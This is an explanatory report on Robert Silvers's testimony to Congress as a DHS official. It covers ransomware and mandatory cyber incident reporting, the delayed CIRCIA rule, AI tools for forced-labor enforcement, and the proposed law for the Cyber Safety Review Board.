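# Robert Silvers's testimony to Congress on cyber and technology threats

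## The 2021 confirmation hearing and Silvers's record before Congress

Robert Silvers is an American lawyer who was Under Secretary for Strategy, Policy, and Plans at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from August 2021 to December 2024, under President Biden. He also chaired the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), a group of officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents and published lessons from them. Silvers testified to Congress at least three times, first as nominee and then as Under Secretary. Cyberattacks were a main subject of both 2021 hearings. The 2023 hearing was about goods made with forced labor in China, and technology came up mostly as a way to trace where a product was made.

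Before entering government in 2011, Silvers was an associate at the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, where he worked only on white-collar criminal defense, according to Bloomberg Law's *Paul Hastings Picks Up Homeland Security's Cyber Lawyer*. Under President Obama, he held several posts at the Department of Homeland Security, including senior counselor to the deputy secretary and, for two years, deputy chief of staff, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. His last post in that administration was Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy. An NYU biography says he oversaw the government's response to cyber incidents and its work with companies and foreign governments on cybersecurity. He then became a partner at Paul Hastings, where he was vice-chair of the privacy and cybersecurity practice and co-chair of the artificial intelligence practice. President Biden announced his nomination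 on April 12, 2021, and it reached the Senate on April 27, according to WordDisk's *Robert P. Silvers*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

The Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans sets policy across DHS, whose agencies guard borders, run immigration services, respond to disasters and defend computer networks. NYU lists the office's fields as counterterrorism, cybersecurity and infrastructure, border security and immigration, international affairs, and trade and economic security. Ropes & Gray (2025), announcing that Silvers had joined the law firm as a partner, put the office's staff at 300 and added AI security and the government's national security reviews of foreign investment to its fields. Network defense belongs to a separate part of DHS, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defense. Silvers therefore spoke to Congress about cyberattacks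 as a policy official, and CISA had its own director to answer for operations.

The known appearances, all of them testimony to Congress, are these:

- **May 27, 2021:** the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, on Silvers's nomination.
- **November 2021:** a hearing on ransomware and on whether companies should have to report cyberattacks.
- **July 11, 2023:** the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, on corporate complicity in human rights abuses.

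Silvers left DHS on December 18, 2024, according to The Record's *Senior DHS official who launched cyber safety review board departs*. He appears not to have testified since, though the list may be incomplete. His law firm biography, Ropes & Gray's *Robert Silvers*, mentions talks at the Munich Security Conference, the Aspen Security Forum and the RSA Conference, but no testimony. Since it omits even the three hearings above, it is weak evidence that there were no later ones.

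### The attacks behind the 2021 hearing

Two recent cyberattacks were on senators' minds at Silvers's hearing. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later tied to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The code gave them a way into the systems of customers who installed the updates, including several federal departments. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. They used ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. The company halted the pipeline for several days, and fuel shortages and higher prices followed.

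The attacks exposed different weaknesses. SolarWinds was an espionage case that embarrassed DHS, because CISA helps other civilian agencies protect their networks. Colonial Pipeline was a private company running critical infrastructure, the government's term for systems such as power, water, pipelines and hospitals whose failure would harm the country. CISA could offer such a company advice and help, but had little power to give it orders.

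On May 12, 2021, President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity. It directed federal agencies to adopt stronger protections, such as encryption and logins that require more than a password, and started work on security standards for software the government buys. It also ordered the creation of the CSRB. A president can direct federal agencies and put conditions on government contractors, but usually needs a law from Congress to place a general duty on private pipeline or hospital operators. That limit was relevant to much of what lawmakers and DHS nominees discussed two weeks later.

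### What senators and nominees said

Silvers appeared on May 27 with two other nominees, John Tien for deputy secretary and Jonathan Meyer for general counsel. Senator Rob Portman of Ohio, the senior Republican on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, opened with the southern border and fentanyl, then turned to cyberattacks. The committee published his full remarks in a press release, *Portman*. He complained that the department responsible for securing federal networks had itself been compromised in the SolarWinds attack. "DHS should be an example for federal agencies, but it was hacked," he said, adding that the department had not followed proper "cyber hygiene", or routine precautions against intruders.

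Portman also concluded from Colonial Pipeline that DHS had to better support the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. He said Congress needed to help by passing new legislation to give the department more authority, but he did not specify what that authority should be. Because Portman was the opposition party's leader on the committee, his remark suggested that a cybersecurity bill could win votes from both parties.

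In his opening statement, Silvers told senators that the same two attacks, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, had shown how urgent it was to secure critical infrastructure and federal networks, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He promised to focus on strengthening the department's work on both. But he sounded more content than Portman with the powers DHS already had. He said the new executive order and the authorities Congress had granted in recent years "set a powerful foundation on which to build," and he did not ask for a new law in the remarks MeriTalk quoted.

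Those remarks did not address Portman's charge directly either. Silvers did not explain how the hackers had got into DHS, or what the department should have done to stop them. He had been in private practice at the time of the breach, so he had no decisions of his own to defend. On Colonial Pipeline, he said that an attack on a single organization could have "devastating and cascading effects", felt downstream by people who had nothing to do with it. He concluded that DHS and other agencies should use every tool "available and appropriate" against such threats. After a week of fuel shortages, this was a fairly strong argument for treating a company's security as a public concern, but it did not settle whether the government should advise companies or compel them.

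Tien came closest to that question. He pointed out that Colonial Pipeline had no obligation to tell CISA about the attack, and he called for partnership between the government and the operators of all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. He, too, did not ask for a legal duty to report, at least in the remarks that MeriTalk quoted. Because the nominees sat together and agreed on most things, readers can easily misattribute Tien's point about reporting to Silvers. Silvers made his own case for mandatory reporting at the ransomware hearing six months later.

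Senator Jackie Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked about the cybersecurity workforce. She said the country faced "a huge shortage" of cybersecurity workers and the recent attacks showed how urgently the government needed them. Silvers agreed and called the shortfall "a national security issue". He said he would work with Rosen and other members to create "pipelines of cyber talent", which would serve the DHS workforce first and then private employers.

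The order matters because DHS and private companies compete for the same specialists, and companies usually pay more. A program that only moved workers between them would not reduce the national shortage. Silvers's answer implied training more people, but he gave no hiring target and named no program or bill.

Silvers also urged the department to look past the latest attacks to "emerging threats". His examples were "threats arising from the adoption of advanced technologies" and danger to the country's economic security and its ability to compete with China "in the century ahead". Both fell within the job he was seeking, since the office handles trade and economic security as well as cyber policy. He did not say in the passage which technologies he meant or how they might cause harm.

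Silvers made these remarks as a nominee, and nominees have good reason to agree with the senators who will vote on them. The committee also gathered more than the spoken exchanges. The official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations of John K. Tien, Robert P. Silvers, and Jonathan E. Meyer* (2022), is 295 pages long for a hearing with three witnesses. Such transcripts commonly include nominees' questionnaires and their answers to questions for the record, which lawmakers send in writing after a hearing. These answers are often more specific than what nominees say at the hearing.

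### Support, opposition and confirmation

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), the country's largest business lobby, endorsed Silvers before the hearing. In a letter to the committee's leaders dated May 26, it said it "strongly supports" the nomination and urged a swift confirmation. It cited his earlier service at DHS, his knowledge of the department, his record of working with many different parties, and his leadership on cybersecurity and supply chain risk both in government and outside it. The Chamber's members include companies that any new cybersecurity rules would bind, so its letter is good evidence that business thought it could work with Silvers, but weaker evidence of what he would do in the post.

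The committee approved Silvers by 9 votes to 4, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate panel approves cyber policy vet Silvers for senior DHS position*. It approved Tien by 10 to 3 and Meyer by 8 to 5. Democrats held seven of the committee's fourteen seats, so at least two Republicans must have voted for Silvers.

On August 5, 2021, Senator Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee, asked the full Senate for unanimous consent to consider the nomination, and no senator objected, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2021). The Senate then confirmed Silvers without a recorded vote. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stated in the Congressional Record's *Confirmation of Robert Peter Silvers* (2021) that he would have voted no if there had been one.

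Hawley gave no reason in that one-sentence statement, and the four senators who voted no in committee do not appear to have published their reasons. At the hearing, Portman criticized what the department had done before any of the three nominees arrived. He spent more of his speech on the border than on cyberattacks, and he did not object in it to Silvers's views on cybersecurity. Silvers took the oath on August 10.

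### The 2023 hearing on forced labor

Silvers's last known appearance, on July 11, 2023, was mainly about forced labor rather than hacking. He testified as chair of the government's Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a body of senators, representatives and executive-branch officials that monitors human rights in China. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, customs officers presume that any product made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list, involves forced labor, and they keep it out unless the importer can show otherwise. In his prepared statement, *Corporate Complicity*, Silvers (2023) reported that officers had targeted more than 4,200 shipments worth over $1.4 billion since June 2022. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, asked why the task force had added only two companies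 to the list in the past year. Silvers replied that the law had provided no money for the task force, which had to borrow staff and build the listing process from nothing. Several members asked about packages worth less than $800, which enter the country through a faster process with less paperwork. Silvers put their number at two to three million a day. He said DHS needed more funding and wanted to work with Congress on modernizing customs law so that officers would get better data on small packages.

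### Artificial intelligence and other technologies

Technology came up at that hearing because supply chains are hard to trace. Silvers said that Vietnam and Malaysia had the most shipments stopped under the law, according to the transcript in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Corporate Complicity* (2023). Cotton or components from Xinjiang can pass through factories in a third country before the finished product reaches an American port, with no sign of their origin on the label. Supply chain mapping software is meant to reconstruct the route by linking trade records from many companies, so that an officer looking at one shipment can also see who supplied the supplier.

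Silvers spoke to Congress about artificial intelligence at this hearing. In his prepared statement, he wrote that DHS was working with industry "to test" AI and machine-learning tools that could speed up tracing and improve analysis at Customs and Border Protection, the DHS agency that inspects imports. He went further when Merkley asked whether the department had begun to spend the money that Congress had appropriated for new technology. Silvers answered that it was already "using several AI-based software supply chain mapping tools", and that importers were buying similar ones. He also described DNA tests that can tell whether cotton comes from Xinjiang. Some of the software may have been in testing while the department already relied on other tools. Silvers gave no figures for how often the tools correctly identified forced labor or wrongly flagged goods made without it.

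In his opening statement, Silvers did cite figures on the law's effects from Altana, a company that sells such software. Altana had calculated that between June 2022 and March 2023, transactions from entities potentially subject to the law fell by about 40 percent and the value of transactions fell by about 50 percent. Silvers later told Merkley that suspicious shipments had declined by 50 percent over the first year, but Altana's 50 percent figure measured the value of transactions, not their number, and covered ten months. A decline is still plausible, and Silvers told the commission that a second mapping company, Sayari, had similar data. Neither figure shows how much the AI tools contributed, since importers had reason to leave Xinjiang as soon as the law took effect. The figures also don't show whether companies found clean suppliers or got better at hiding the old ones. Silvers acknowledged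 the second possibility when he told Merkley that DHS was watching for firms that disguise the origin of goods by routing them through third countries or shell companies.

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, came closest to the theme of competition with China that Silvers had raised in 2021 when she asked what the United States might lose by building up its own industry and trading less with China. Silvers backed the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor factories, and called a domestic supply chain for such goods "critical to our future". He thought the country could pursue one and still keep some influence over Chinese labor practices. But he conceded that decades of experience had shown the limits of that influence, and said the United States had much more control over what it let into its market.

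Silvers said little about AI in his testimony. He did not mention it in either of his prepared statements from 2021. The reference to "advanced technologies" at the confirmation hearing could include AI, but it could as easily mean quantum computing or 5G networks, and it does not show what Silvers thought of any of them. In 2023 he presented AI to Congress as a tool for customs enforcement and did not discuss it as a danger or ask for a law to regulate it.

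Silvers's work outside the hearing room was broader. Ropes & Gray, the law firm where he is a partner, credits him with a leading part in developing AI security regulations while at DHS, and his résumé includes helping to run an AI practice at Paul Hastings before that. This experience shows that he knew the subject, but not what he would have told lawmakers had they asked.

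## The November 2021 hearing on ransomware and incident reporting

Silvers had been Under Secretary for three months when he testified to Congress again on November 17, 2021, and this time he asked it to pass a law. Two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee, one on cybersecurity and one on intelligence and counterterrorism, held a joint hearing on what DHS was doing about ransomware. Brandon Wales, the executive director of CISA, and Jeremy Sheridan, the head of investigations at the Secret Service, testified with him. The Secret Service is part of DHS and investigates financial crime as well as guarding presidents.

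The three witnesses filed a joint prepared statement, *A Whole-of-Government Approach to Combatting Ransomware* (Silvers, Wales and Sheridan, 2021). It uses "we" throughout, so its claims are the department's as well as Silvers's. The remarks that are his alone come from the questioning, which two trade news sites covered.

### The department's strategy

The statement called ransomware "a financially motivated crime" and argued that the government could not beat it by working on only one aspect. It proposed disrupting the criminals, making likely victims more resilient, policing the virtual currency exchanges and online markets that criminals use, pressing countries that shelter attackers, and forming coalitions with friendly governments.

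Most of the evidence on disrupting criminals came from the Secret Service, and some of it was several years old. The agency and its partners had shut down two services that laundered money for cybercriminals, Western Express in 2013 and BTC-e in 2017. In the most recent case, in September 2021, a court sentenced Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American, to more than 11 years in prison and ordered him to pay over $30 million in restitution. He had laundered money, including the proceeds of a North Korean theft from a Maltese bank. The statement did not connect the case to ransomware.

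Silvers had more to report on resilience. In March 2021, DHS had begun a 60-day "sprint" against ransomware, the first of six on cybersecurity, to speed up existing work and remove obstacles. The Secret Service ran a simulated attack with state and local governments, the Coast Guard held exercises with state responders, and CISA and the Treasury Department met with companies that sell cyber insurance. In July, DHS and other agencies opened StopRansomware.gov, a website that collects the government's advice. CISA also published technical warnings about particular ransomware groups and set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which agencies and technology companies plan defenses together.

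The statement cited the Treasury Department's sanctions on SUEX, a Russia-based cryptocurrency exchange that had handled illicit proceeds from at least eight kinds of ransomware. These were the first U.S. sanctions on a cryptocurrency exchange. Such sanctions bar Americans from doing business with the exchange, which makes it harder for criminals to turn ransoms into ordinary money. They were probably the most concrete step in the statement, though the Treasury imposed them rather than DHS.

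Silvers and the other two witnesses wrote in less detail about diplomacy. They said the United States should condemn countries that harbor cybercriminals, but did not name any. They gave more detail about coalitions, writing that officials from more than 30 countries had met in late October at the invitation of the United States and that DHS had joined working groups on ransomware with the European Union and South Korea.

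The statement listed exercises, meetings, websites and prosecutions, but gave no estimate of whether attacks or ransom payments had fallen as a result.

### Three points for Congress

The statement ended with three points on legislation. The first and firmest was about incident reporting. "Cyber incidents are underreported," Silvers and his colleagues said, and the department backed a law requiring victims to report them. Without reports, DHS could not measure the risk to the country, help others prepare for the same attack or go after the people responsible. As a nominee in May, Silvers had praised the powers DHS already had, but he and his colleagues now told Congress that "new authorities are necessary" to understand the full scope of ransomware. They did not say which companies the law should cover, how quickly a victim should report or which agency should receive the report.

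The second point was mainly praise for Congress's support of cyber training for state, local, tribal and territorial police. Much of that training takes place at the National Computer Forensics Institute, which teaches police officers, prosecutors and judges to investigate cybercrime at no cost to them or their agencies. As an example of its value, the statement cited a 2019 ransomware attack on a Louisiana sheriff's office, to which officers trained at the institute responded.

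Third, the department wanted wider powers for the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, to investigate money laundering that involves digital assets. Both agencies already pursued cybercriminals, and ransomware gangs take payment in virtual currency and profit only if they can move it. The statement did not explain what existing law prevented the two agencies from doing.

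### What the members pressed for

Silvers was supporting a reporting bill that Congress was already considering. The cybersecurity subcommittee, chaired by Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, had taken testimony from industry on the House bill, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Stakeholder Perspectives on the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act*. In her opening statement in *A Whole-of-Government Approach to Combatting Ransomware*, Clarke (2021) said that after years of debate she was "confident" that Congress would pass mandatory reporting as part of the annual defense bill. She wanted the witnesses to explain how more information about incidents and ransom payments would help.

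Representative Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the other subcommittee, was more concerned with schools and hospitals. Slotkin (2021), in *A Whole-of-Government Approach to Combatting Ransomware*, said that her state's leading school insurer had dealt with ransomware attacks on 43 Michigan districts since the start of 2019, and that superintendents feared their schools might soon be uninsurable. When Michigan State University refused to pay a $6 million ransom, the attackers leaked personal information affecting more than 9,000 students. She asked how local communities could get federal help quickly. She also said that annual ransom payments had grown from about $37 million to over $406 million between 2017 and 2020. Such totals can include only payments that someone has disclosed or traced.

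The senior Republicans asked for other things, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Pfluger & Garbarino Opening Statements In Hearing On Ransomware* (2021). Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York wanted CISA to have enough resources to help small organizations and the Secret Service to have the powers it needed to investigate. Two school districts in the part of Long Island he represented had suffered cyberattacks that year. Representative August Pfluger of Texas wanted to know how agencies were working together and protecting Americans' privacy, and what the threat would look like in three months, nine months and several years. Neither mentioned mandatory reporting in his opening statement. Pfluger also complained about the "safe havens" that Russia and China gave hackers. Much of the questioning was about Russia.

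### Had Russian attacks fallen?

President Biden had met Russian President Vladimir Putin in June 2021 and given him a list of 16 critical sectors he called "off-limits" to cyberattacks. In a July phone call, Biden told Putin that he expected Russia to act against ransomware gangs on its soil, even when the state was not behind them. At the hearing, five months after the meeting, members of both parties wanted to know whether these efforts had worked. About half of them asked about Russia, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers seek metrics for Russian ransomware cooperation*. "We need to see the metrics," Pfluger told the witnesses. Representative Tom Malinowski, a New Jersey Democrat, said that Putin could shut the gangs down "in a day if he wanted to".

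"I can't make a definitive assessment at this time," Silvers answered, according to FCW's *Federal government still in the dark on ransomware*. He explained that "the vast majority of ransomware incidents are not reported to the government". SC Media reported that he also said a few months was too short a period to judge. That second reason would have applied even if every incident had been reported, since a gang can stop attacking for a summer and then resume. Silvers added that the administration had been direct with Russia and was not "sitting around and waiting" for it to act.

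Sheridan said the Secret Service had made more than 937 arrests for cyber fraud, prevented over $2 billion in losses and returned more than $55 million to victims. These figures measured the agency's work on cyber fraud in general, not Russia's behavior, and the witnesses conceded that no measures specific to Russia existed yet. Slotkin said she saw no evidence that Russia was helping, and that she expected to be "back here having that conversation with metrics" a year after the summit.

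Other officials had answered more readily. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said at a White House press briefing the week before that the government had seen "a decrease in some key actors" among the major groups, though she could not say whether it would last. Bryan Vorndran, who led the FBI's cyber division, testified to a different House committee on November 16, the day before Silvers. He said the FBI had "not seen a decrease" in ransomware attacks from Russia over the previous couple of months, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Cracking Down on Ransomware* (2021). He warned that the FBI saw, at best, about 20 percent of intrusions in the country.

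These answers do not necessarily conflict. Neuberger was talking about certain groups and Vorndran about attacks as a whole, and when one gang stops, others can take over its business. It is also hard to say what counts as a Russian attack. SC Media pointed out that one gang may write the software, another rent it and a third sell access to the victim's network, each from a different country. Silvers claimed the least of the three officials, and his answer was the most defensible given how little the government could see, though it also suited a department that wanted a reporting law.

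### Why counting reports can mislead

An invented example shows why the gap in reporting matters. Suppose criminals carry out 100 ransomware attacks in one year and victims report 25 of them to the government. The next year there are only 80 attacks, but victims report 32 of them, or 40 percent, perhaps because a famous case has alarmed them. Reports have risen by 28 percent while attacks have fallen by 20 percent, so an official who looked only at the reports would tell Congress that the problem was getting worse.

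Anyone who knew the two reporting rates could correct for this, since 25 divided by 0.25 is 100 attacks and 32 divided by 0.40 is 80. But calculating the rates requires the total number of attacks, which is the missing figure. A rough guess at the rate would not be enough. If the first year's rate could be anywhere from 20 to 30 percent, 25 reports could mean between 83 and 125 attacks, a range too wide to show a fall of 20.

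A reporting law would help by bringing the reporting rate closer to 100 percent among the organizations it covers. But Silvers could not have used it to learn what happened in the summer of 2021, and it would make trends harder to read at first. Reports would jump when the duty began, whether or not attacks increased, so a fair comparison would require two years of data collected under the same rules. Even then, nobody could draw conclusions about Russia from the count unless investigators could also work out who was behind each attack.

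### Who should receive the reports

By November 2021, the administration's witnesses agreed that companies should have to report cyber incidents, but had not settled whether the reports should go to CISA alone or to the FBI as well. Vorndran asked the Oversight Committee for "full and immediate access" for the FBI. He said a trained agent could reach any doorstep in the country within an hour, and the FBI could track and freeze stolen money if it heard soon enough. He added that a 24-hour delay could decide whether a business survived. At the same hearing, Chris Inglis, the National Cyber Director, said the administration supported reporting to both.

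CISA's officials put it a little differently. At another congressional hearing, Eric Goldstein, who ran the agency's cybersecurity division, spoke of reports going to CISA and "to be shared with our partners in federal law enforcement", according to The Record's *Biden administration officials endorse ransomware reporting rules*. That could mean the FBI would get its information second-hand. Wales tried to calm the dispute when a member raised it at Silvers's hearing. He said that none of the proposed changes would alter CISA's role as the lead for civilian cyber defense, and that whatever Congress passed, the FBI and other agencies that needed the information would get it "as soon as possible". Vorndran wanted the law to require the speed that Wales was only promising.

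CISA mainly uses incident reports to warn other potential victims, while the FBI uses them to catch the attackers. The same report usually serves both purposes, but not always. Representative James Comer of Kentucky, the senior Republican on the Oversight Committee, cited press reports that the FBI had obtained the key to unlock victims' files after an attack on the software company Kaseya, but had held it for three weeks while it prepared an operation against the gang. Vorndran replied that the FBI had to weigh short-term help against lasting disruption, and that it had needed time to check that a tool written by criminals was safe to use. Comer did not link the case to the reporting bills, but it helps explain why a company might care which agency it tells first.

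### The law and the unfinished rule

Congress passed the law Clarke had predicted, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in March 2022, but as part of a large spending bill rather than the bill she had expected. Companies will report cyber incidents to CISA under the act, which also created a ransomware task force chaired jointly by CISA and the FBI.

Iranga Kahangama, an assistant secretary in Silvers's office, took over the subject in Congress. He testified on June 28, 2022, at a hearing that Slotkin held in East Lansing, Michigan. In their joint prepared statement, *Combating Ransomware* (2022), Kahangama and Hartman, a CISA official, thanked Congress for CIRCIA and described how gangs under pressure from the police form new groups and move on to new victims. Slotkin had wanted metrics within a year of the Biden–Putin summit. That year had passed, but the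 statement gave no count of Russian attacks. Slotkin cited a finding by SonicWall, a private security firm, that ransomware attacks in the United States had risen by 98 percent in 2021 (House Homeland Security Committee, *Combating Ransomware*, 2022). Kahangama appeared again on May 23, 2023, at a hearing on threats from China, including cyber threats to critical infrastructure (Mitchell, *House Homeland Security panel hears from security officials on China threats*, 2023).

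CIRCIA's duty to report begins only when a rule written by CISA takes effect. Congress set the deadlines and left the details to that rule. Covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA will also be able to subpoena companies for information, and the government can take those that refuse to court.

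CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, while Silvers was still in office. According to *US*, Poireault's (2026) overview for Infosecurity Magazine, the rule would cover any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business. It would also cover some organizations regardless of size, such as hospitals, communications providers and certain defense contractors. Frank Balonis, an executive at the security company Kiteworks, put the number of covered organizations at about 316,000. Organizations would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years. In return, their reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the government could not use them as evidence in enforcement actions.

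*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) cites the agency's regulatory agenda, which shows that many commenters wanted CISA to cover fewer organizations, reduce the burden and align the rule more closely with other federal reporting requirements. According to Poireault, about 72,000 defense contractors and subcontractors that the rule would cover already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department. They could therefore have to report the same attack twice, under different requirements, when they have few people to spare for paperwork. But each organization that CISA exempts also makes the national picture of cyber incidents less complete, and Silvers and his colleagues had asked Congress to help complete it.

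The rule is well behind schedule. HSToday reported early in the process that DHS meant to finish within 24 months. CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, and set a new target of September. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a DHS shutdown. Late that month, Sean Cairncross, the current National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). This suggests the objections about overlap had some effect, though the final text is not yet public.

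CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, advised companies that they could still argue for changes during the review. Mascellino reported that the rule was still pending on November 10. CISA had released a more detailed reporting form the day before, but only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Five years after Silvers told the House that most ransomware incidents went unreported, pipeline companies and hospitals still do not have to report them to CISA.

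## The request for a law on the Cyber Safety Review Board

Silvers also wanted Congress to write the CSRB into law, but he is not known to have testified about it. DHS sent Congress a bill to do this in April 2023, and his only known hearing after that was on forced labor. Any written answers about the board from his 2021 hearings would predate the bill by more than a year. His known arguments for the law come from conferences and interviews, and mostly other people debated the board in front of lawmakers.

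### How the board worked

The board had 15 members. The first took their seats in February 2022, nine months after President Biden's executive order. Some members came from agencies such as the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the FBI, and others from companies and research groups. Silvers's deputy was Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane, train and road accidents to find their causes, not to punish anyone.

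Only the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of CISA could assign cases to the board's members, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). Federal News Network reported that Silvers listed the questions that guided the choice at a think tank event in 2024: whether the incident was severe, whether a deep study would turn up new facts or others had already examined it closely, and whether a review was in the national interest.

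The board then asked companies and experts for interviews and documents, and published its findings with recommendations. It could not compel anyone to cooperate. A company that has just been breached may face lawsuits and regulators, so its lawyers have good reason to withhold the most useful details.

The board completed three reviews. The first, published in July 2022, examined a flaw in Log4j, free software used around the world. The second, in August 2023, examined Lapsus$, a hacker group that extorted well-known companies and government agencies.

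The third, in April 2024, covered the May 2023 breach of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, in which hackers linked to China reached the accounts of senior U.S. officials. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, quotes its finding that the company's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had also failed to notice that intruders had compromised its "cryptographic crown jewels" until a customer alerted it. The company accepted the findings. It had cooperated throughout, so the review showed that the board could write a harsh report without compelling anyone, but also that a company that cooperated might be harshly criticized.

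### What the DHS bill proposed

The board's members voted on April 24, 2023, to approve the text that went to Congress, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. The bill would have kept the board inside DHS and required the secretary to maintain it. The president and the secretary would each have kept the power to start a review. Two-thirds of the members, acting together, would have gained that power, and the CISA director would have lost it.

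The secretary would appoint up to 20 board members, split almost evenly between government and outside members. Seven federal bodies would have guaranteed seats: DHS, CISA, the Defense and Justice Departments, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Outside members would serve two-year terms without pay, hold security clearances, and stay out of any review in which their employer had a financial interest. The secretary would pick a federal member as chair and an outside member as deputy.

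Before issuing a subpoena, the chair would first have to ask for the information and get an inadequate reply or none. Then two-thirds of the federal members voting would have to agree, which means seven if the board is full and all ten federal members vote. The federal members would have to consider whether more time or another conversation might produce the evidence, and whether a subpoena would disrupt a criminal investigation or diplomacy. Outside members could recommend a subpoena but not deliberate or vote on it. If a company refused to comply, the chair could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court could hold the company in contempt.

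The bill protected evidence that companies gave voluntarily, including in reply to a request from the chair. Nobody could obtain it under freedom of information laws, sue a company for providing it, or use the submission as evidence in court. Regulators could not act against a company based on that material alone, but they could use it when writing general rules, and prosecutors could use the information to pursue the hackers. Evidence obtained by subpoena had none of these protections, though the board could withhold it from the public where other laws allowed. A company that expected a subpoena would therefore do better to hand over its documents first.

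Under the bill, the secretary would have to give the board permanent staff and could borrow more from other agencies, but the text did not specify or authorize any funding.

### Silvers's argument

Silvers argued for the bill that same week at the RSA Conference, a cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. He said Congress should "put its stamp on" the board and give it a foundation for more money and staff, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. He also wanted the board to have subpoena power, but expected it to use that power only "in rare instances". He said the NTSB "almost never uses it" because people cooperate.

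People may cooperate with the NTSB partly because it can compel them, so the comparison supports Silvers better than it first appears. But airlines and aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval to operate. Most software companies do not, so they might resist more often.

In the same remarks, Silvers said the board had achieved a lot by asking for information. For the Log4j review, it had heard from Apache, the organization that manages the software, and even from representatives of the Chinese government. He discussed the bill again that September on *The Lawfare Podcast* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2023) and at the 2024 event, where he stressed that each review was labor-intensive, "a really deep dive factual investigation" that required coordinating interviews across many companies.

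### The debate in Congress

Other DHS officials did raise the proposed law in testimony. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas told several committees that Congress needed to write the board into law, according to The Record. CISA Director Jen Easterly appeared before the House cybersecurity subcommittee on April 27, 2023 (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *CISA 2025*, 2023). Representative Eric Swalwell of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted more detail on the request for subpoena power (Inside Cybersecurity, *Rep. Swalwell quizzes CISA chief on subpoena power request*).

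The fullest discussion came on January 17, 2024, at a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which had approved Silvers's nomination. Neither Silvers nor anyone else from DHS testified. The transcript, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), lists three witnesses: Tarah Wheeler, who ran a security company for small businesses; John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for 80 large technology firms; and Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

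All three saw a use for the board, though two were unimpressed by its first reports. Wheeler said the recommendations amounted to installing updates and using better login protection, adding, "we already knew that". She wanted to know where an organization's procedures had failed at each step. Miller's members thought Log4j was an obvious choice but questioned the Lapsus$ review, which had studied a group of hackers instead of a single incident and repeated much existing advice.

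Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, counted at least 14 government bodies that already reviewed cyber incidents and asked what a permanent board would add. Herr answered that it could look for causes without assigning fault and revisit old incidents whose importance became clear only later. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, worried that nobody would act on the board's findings, as often happens with the NTSB's recommendations. Herr replied that the law at least requires aviation regulators to consider those recommendations, and he suggested a similar duty for a few federal agencies, which DHS's bill did not include.

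The senators also asked about AI. Senator Hawley spent his time on a subject other than the board, pressing Miller on whether families should be able to sue over harm from AI chatbots. Senator Rosen asked how the board was taking account of AI, and Wheeler said the board could help by showing how attackers and defenders had used AI in particular incidents.

### Should the board have subpoena power?

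Wheeler thought an independent board should "absolutely" have subpoena power, but the existing board should not. The existing board's industry members could appear to be using the power to attack competitors, and companies could see its use by officials as an indirect way to regulate them.

DHS had dealt with the first problem by leaving the vote to federal members. Miller did not think that was enough, since a company could still receive a subpoena from a board on which its rivals sat. The bill was weaker on the second problem, because it stopped regulators from using evidence against a company that had volunteered it but did not protect evidence the board had compelled. Miller's members wanted everything protected, "whether voluntarily provided or otherwise". That would have reassured them but removed much of the incentive to cooperate early.

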